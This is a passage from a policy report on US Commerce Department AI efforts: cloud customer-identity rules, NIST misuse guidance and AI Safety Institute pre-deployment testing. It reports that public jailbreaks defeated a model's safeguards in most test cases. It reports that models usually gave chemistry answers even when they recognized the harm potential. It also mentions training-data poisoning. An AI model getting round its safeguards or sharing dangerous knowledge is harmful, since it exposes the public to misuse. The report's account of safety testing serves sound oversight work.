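The Center for Democracy & Technology called two years of record keeping disproportionate because it applied to every foreign customer, even without any sign of abuse. Both the center and Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that the stored data would attract hackers. The center also saw a conflict with European data protection law, which often requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. Replying to earlier comments about foreign law, BIS had said the data was either not protected by those laws or covered by an exemption, which it did not name. It defended the two-year requirement as necessary for law enforcement.

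Voci and ITIF warned that foreign customers would move to non-US providers to avoid the checks and the risk of American surveillance. European governments already worried about US access to their citizens' data, and some favored local cloud companies. The Chamber suggested checking only customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting allies. BIS's main concession was to require the Secretary to consider the harm to American providers before restricting a person or country. That did not address customers who might leave because of the routine checks, and BIS did not estimate how many would. The Chamber also rejected the comparison with banks, whose rules BIS had cited in general terms as a precedent. It argued that banks in most countries follow common international standards, while foreign cloud companies generally do not check identities.

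A more serious legal objection concerned only the AI reports. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless an exception applies. Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that section 7.308 conflicted with this law. Richard Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Robert Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence. The Chamber, the Center for Democracy & Technology and SIIA (2024) raised the same objection.

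BIS had written that its proposal did not conflict with any federal rules, but it had not explained how the reports would comply with the Act. One of the Act's exceptions applies when the customer consents, and BIS could have told providers to obtain consent at sign-up, but the draft mentioned only notifying customers. Without that or a similar change, section 7.308 would have been vulnerable in court.

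### The safety case for checking customers

Egan and Heim (2023) made the case for checks specifically on AI developers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in the month that Biden signed his order. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. They pointed out that US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them. They opposed a ban on renting because American providers would lose business and China would be encouraged to build its own supply. They argued that a cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a seller cannot recall an exported chip. Identity checks would also let officials see who was building the most capable models,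 and could later help enforce safety rules.

Egan and Heim's scheme was much narrower than BIS's, which would have checked foreign customers who rented a single small server. Theirs would apply only to customers using about as much computing as the leading models of 2023 had needed, which meant a handful of training runs. The paper therefore supports the purpose of section 7.308 much better than it supports the general identity checks, and industry's complaints about cost are weaker against a scheme that small. Egan and Heim also agreed with the Chamber on what providers can see. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can calculate a customer's total operations without looking at its code or data.

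Egan and Heim acknowledged several gaps. A customer could divide a large project among providers, for example by using 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three companies. Bank customers had done the same with cash when banks began reporting transactions above $10,000. Cloud providers could detect such splitting by comparing records, but antitrust law might restrict competitors from sharing them. Providers would also struggle to verify what a customer was doing, since running a finished model can take as much computing as training one. Smaller specialized models that could help with biochemical weapons or cyberattacks would escape the checks. Customers could also turn to providers abroad unless other countries adopted similar rules.

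### What still has a legal basis in 2026

BIS does not appear to have finalized the proposal or formally withdrawn it. Cloud providers therefore have no duty under it to check anyone.

Lutnick could still finalize the part of the proposal based on Trump's 2021 order, which covers the identity checks, the exemptions and the power to restrict accounts by person or country. On 24 March 2026, Trump extended the underlying emergency for another year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) lists Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken under that emergency and marks only Biden's order as revoked. Lutnick does not have to finalize the rules, because Trump's order required the Secretary only to propose them.

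The AI training reports and the explicit duty to make foreign resellers check their customers came from Biden's order and lost their mandate when it ended. Trump's order refers to people who sublease American cloud services, so BIS might argue that it supports some checks on resellers' customers, but it has no provision on AI training. Reviving section 7.308 would probably take a new presidential order, and BIS would still have to resolve the conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

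## Guidance and model testing at NIST

NIST got further with its part of the order than BIS did, mainly because voluntary guidance is ready to use once published. On 26 July 2024, the deadline in Biden's order, NIST published three finished documents and the first draft of a fourth. It completed a fifth that November. NIST's AI Safety Institute also tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

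### The publications

| Publication | Date | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | 26 July 2024 | Apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI | Final |
| Secure software practices (SP 800-218A) | 26 July 2024 | Extend the Secure Software Development Framework to AI models | Final |
| Global standards plan (AI 100-5) | 26 July 2024 | Guide US work on international AI standards | Final |
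| Synthetic content report (AI 100-4) | November 2024 | Compare ways to label and detect AI-generated content | Final |
| Misuse guidelines (AI 800-1) | July 2024, revised January 2025 | Help developers prevent deliberate misuse of powerful models | Second draft |

The generative AI profile is a companion to the general risk framework that NIST released in January 2023. The profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including false statements that sound confident, leaks of personal data and help with weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions in response. It is meant for organizations in any industry, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *NIST releases its Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), so a hospital and a bank would each have to choose the actions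 that suit them.

An attacker can corrupt an AI model without touching its code by planting misleading examples in its training data, a problem that ordinary programs do not have. In its secure software practices, NIST therefore advised developers to check the origin and integrity of their training data and to protect a model's weights as carefully as its code.

NIST's synthetic content report compared two main ways to identify AI-generated images, audio and text. Developers can mark the content with a hidden watermark or a record of its origin, or others can use software to look for signs that AI made it. People can remove the marks, however, and detection software makes mistakes. NIST also started a public challenge to improve detection, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The standards plan identified subjects that were ready for international standards, such as shared terms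 and testing methods, and others that needed more research first.

### The draft guidelines on misuse

NIST never finished its misuse guidelines, which covered the models that most worried Biden's advisers. The AI Safety Institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March (NIST, 2025). Trump revoked the order on 20 January.

In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the institute dealt only with deliberate misuse and left out accidents. It included present harms, such as fake sexual images of real people, as well as possible future ones, such as help with biological weapons. It set developers seven objectives:

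1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from theft, if necessary.
4. Measure the risk of releasing it.
5. Reduce the risk before release.
6. Watch for misuse and respond to it.
7. Tell the public and other companies how the developer manages the risk.

Under the guidance, a developer should study similar models already in use before training a new one, to forecast the new model's capabilities. It should then write "threat profiles" describing who might misuse the model, the steps they would have to take and which of those steps the model could help with. If safety depends on keeping the weights secret, the developer should build the model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

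Testing can start with cheap automated tests and move on to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should get the best performance they can out of the model, for example by fine-tuning it, because an attacker might do the same. The red team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would.

The institute recommended that developers monitor a model's use after release, while respecting privacy, and plan their response to incidents. It also recommended paying outsiders who find flaws, promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and publishing regular reports on the model's risks and safeguards.

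### Following one risk through to release

Suppose a developer plans a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and one of its threat profiles describes criminal gangs that break into hospital computers and demand ransoms. Practice 1.3 in the draft asks the developer to estimate how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, compared with what the gangs can already do. The developer thinks that gangs will carry out 20 successful attacks a year with existing tools, at an average cost of $2 million each, and would carry out 30 if they also had the new model without safeguards. The model's "marginal risk" is the extra ten attacks, or $20 million a year. (These figures are invented.)

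The developer trains the model and adds safeguards, and its red team's results suggest that these would prevent 80% of the extra attacks. The remaining two would cost $4 million a year, which is within the developer's limit of $6 million. But practice 5.3 recommends considering a "margin of safety", because attackers keep learning how to get around safeguards. If the safeguards later prevented only half of the extra attacks, the remaining five would cost $10 million. The developer should therefore consider stronger safeguards, more testing or a more limited release, perhaps only to vetted security companies.

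The developer chose the $6 million limit itself, so a less cautious company could set its limit at $12 million, release the same model immediately and still say that it had followed the guidelines. The estimates are also uncertain. The institute acknowledged that companies may be unable to imitate a real attacker's skills and resources, and that a model's results on one task may not predict its performance on another.

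### How the institute answered its commenters

Industry groups had raised similar doubts about the first draft. SIIA wanted the institute to recognize how hard misuse risk is to measure, and to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for it. SIIA also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. In the second draft, the institute conceded that developers might not be able to meet every objective with current science and let them use alternative practices. It also added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, according to FR Tracker, a site that follows the Federal Register.

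Another complaint was that the first draft left too much of the work to the original developer. The second draft added suggestions for cloud providers, app stores, outside evaluators and others, which the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed. Most of the practices still concerned the original developer, which seems reasonable because the developer knows the most about the model and can act earliest. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the institute's approach but asked for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to systems in which several AI agents interact. The second draft recommended sharing verified reports of misuse with other developers and incident databases.

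The guidelines are hardest to apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model cannot monitor its use, block criminals from using it or withdraw it. The institute suggested first offering the model through an online service, where the developer can watch for misuse, and releasing the weights later. It also stressed marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, which helps open developers when similar tools are already available. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

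Commerce's telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), considered whether the government should restrict open models. It received more than 300 comments and published its report on 30 July 2024. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring the risks and not immediately restricting the release of model weights, but it left room for restrictions if later evidence justified them. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, welcomed the report in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024), and Axios (2024) counted start-ups, Meta and IBM among the winners. NTIA acknowledged, however, that evidence of a serious danger might emerge only after a dangerous model existed. If its developer had already released the weights, restrictions would come too late for that model.

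### The AI Safety Institute

Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute in Britain in November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Within a year, the institute had a consortium of about 280 members, including companies, universities and civil society groups, to help develop its methods. In October 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum that gave the institute a central role in the government's testing of advanced models. Commerce also organized an international network of similar institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November.

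The institute could not make companies hand over their models, so it negotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Signed in August 2024, they gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The companies were not required to adopt the suggestions.

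### What the first published test found

The American and British institutes first published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared it with the previous version and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these scores:

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model |
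|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Improving other AI models (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are small. In the American cybersecurity test, Claude solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. In the test on improving other AI models, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the largest improvement humans had achieved.

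The American testers also gave Claude multiple-choice questions about biological research. It did about as well as the comparison models and, in most cases, much worse than human experts. When the testers let it use specialized biology software, it scored higher and sometimes beat the experts. A test of the model alone could therefore underestimate what someone with the right software could do with it.

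The results on safeguards were worse. In most cases, publicly available "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, defeated the built-in safeguards. The British testers also routinely got past them. An automated grader helped judge the American results, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

The Center for AI Policy found the results on biology and safeguards alarming. The jailbreaks are good evidence that refusals alone would not stop a determined user. But other models had the same weakness, and a company can add other protections, such as monitoring. The biology results are weaker evidence of danger, because answering research questions is much easier than making a weapon. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

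Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published them on 19 November. They also tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published those results in December.

### Money, staff and the choice of partners

NIST was short of money for this work. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress let it spend up to $10 million on the institute but cut NIST's total budget by about a tenth, to $1.46 billion. Britain had started its own effort with £100 million. The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that NIST's staff were working in buildings with leaking roofs and black mold. Anthropic, whose models the institute would test, had called in 2023 for $15 million more for NIST's AI work, according to SC Media.

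Biden asked Congress for nearly $50 million more for NIST's AI work in 2025, but Congress kept most of the government close to its 2024 funding. NIST still finished most of its documents on time, which suggests it had enough people to write guidance. Testing is more expensive because it takes specialists and computing power for every new model.

In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about reports that the institute planned to fund outside AI safety research, including at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. They complained that NIST had announced no competition for the money, and that much research in the field was "self-referential" and had not gone through proper scientific review. NIST replied publicly that it had made no funding decisions and was considering a competitive process. The committee was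 right to ask for open competition, though its letter did not identify any improper award.

### Does voluntary guidance matter?

Safety advocates complained mainly that companies could ignore everything NIST wrote. The problem outlasted Biden's order. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that claims about AI safety still depended on tests by the companies or by evaluators they had chosen.

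NIST could not make its guidance compulsory, but lawmakers can give it legal weight. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defense if they discover a violation through an internal review and substantially follow NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. The misuse guidelines would be harder to use this way because they let each developer set its own limit on risk.

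### The institute under Trump

The revocation of Biden's order did not close the institute, because Raimondo, rather than the order, had created it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June, Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as cover for "censorship and regulations". He told it to be industry's main government contact for testing, to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. He also wanted it to oppose burdensome regulation abroad.

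The center kept much of its old testing work under the new remit. That September, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than leading American models. In May 2026 it agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reported that the center had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Both were still in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center now had agreements with five developers, compared with two under Raimondo.

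It also kept writing guidance, and in early 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which is meant to make test results more valid and easier to reproduce. In March it began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, on ways to test models without exposing the secrets of developers or test data owners, according to NIST. In July, NIST launched a platform that grades models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

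The center changed its name again that fall and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump signed an order in September making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

In October, Scale AI published a chemistry test that it had developed with the center. Scale tried the 600 questions on about 30 leading models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognized that the information could be used for harm. The scores measure knowledge of chemistry and willingness to share it, but not how much a model would help a novice make something dangerous, which is harder to measure.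 On 24 November, the center published a draft on measuring such help, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February 2027.

NIST still lists the AI Risk Management Framework on its topic page, and the four finished documents from 2024 remain available. The misuse guidelines do not seem to have passed the second draft. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passed the bill, a future secretary could no longer abolish the center on their own authority.
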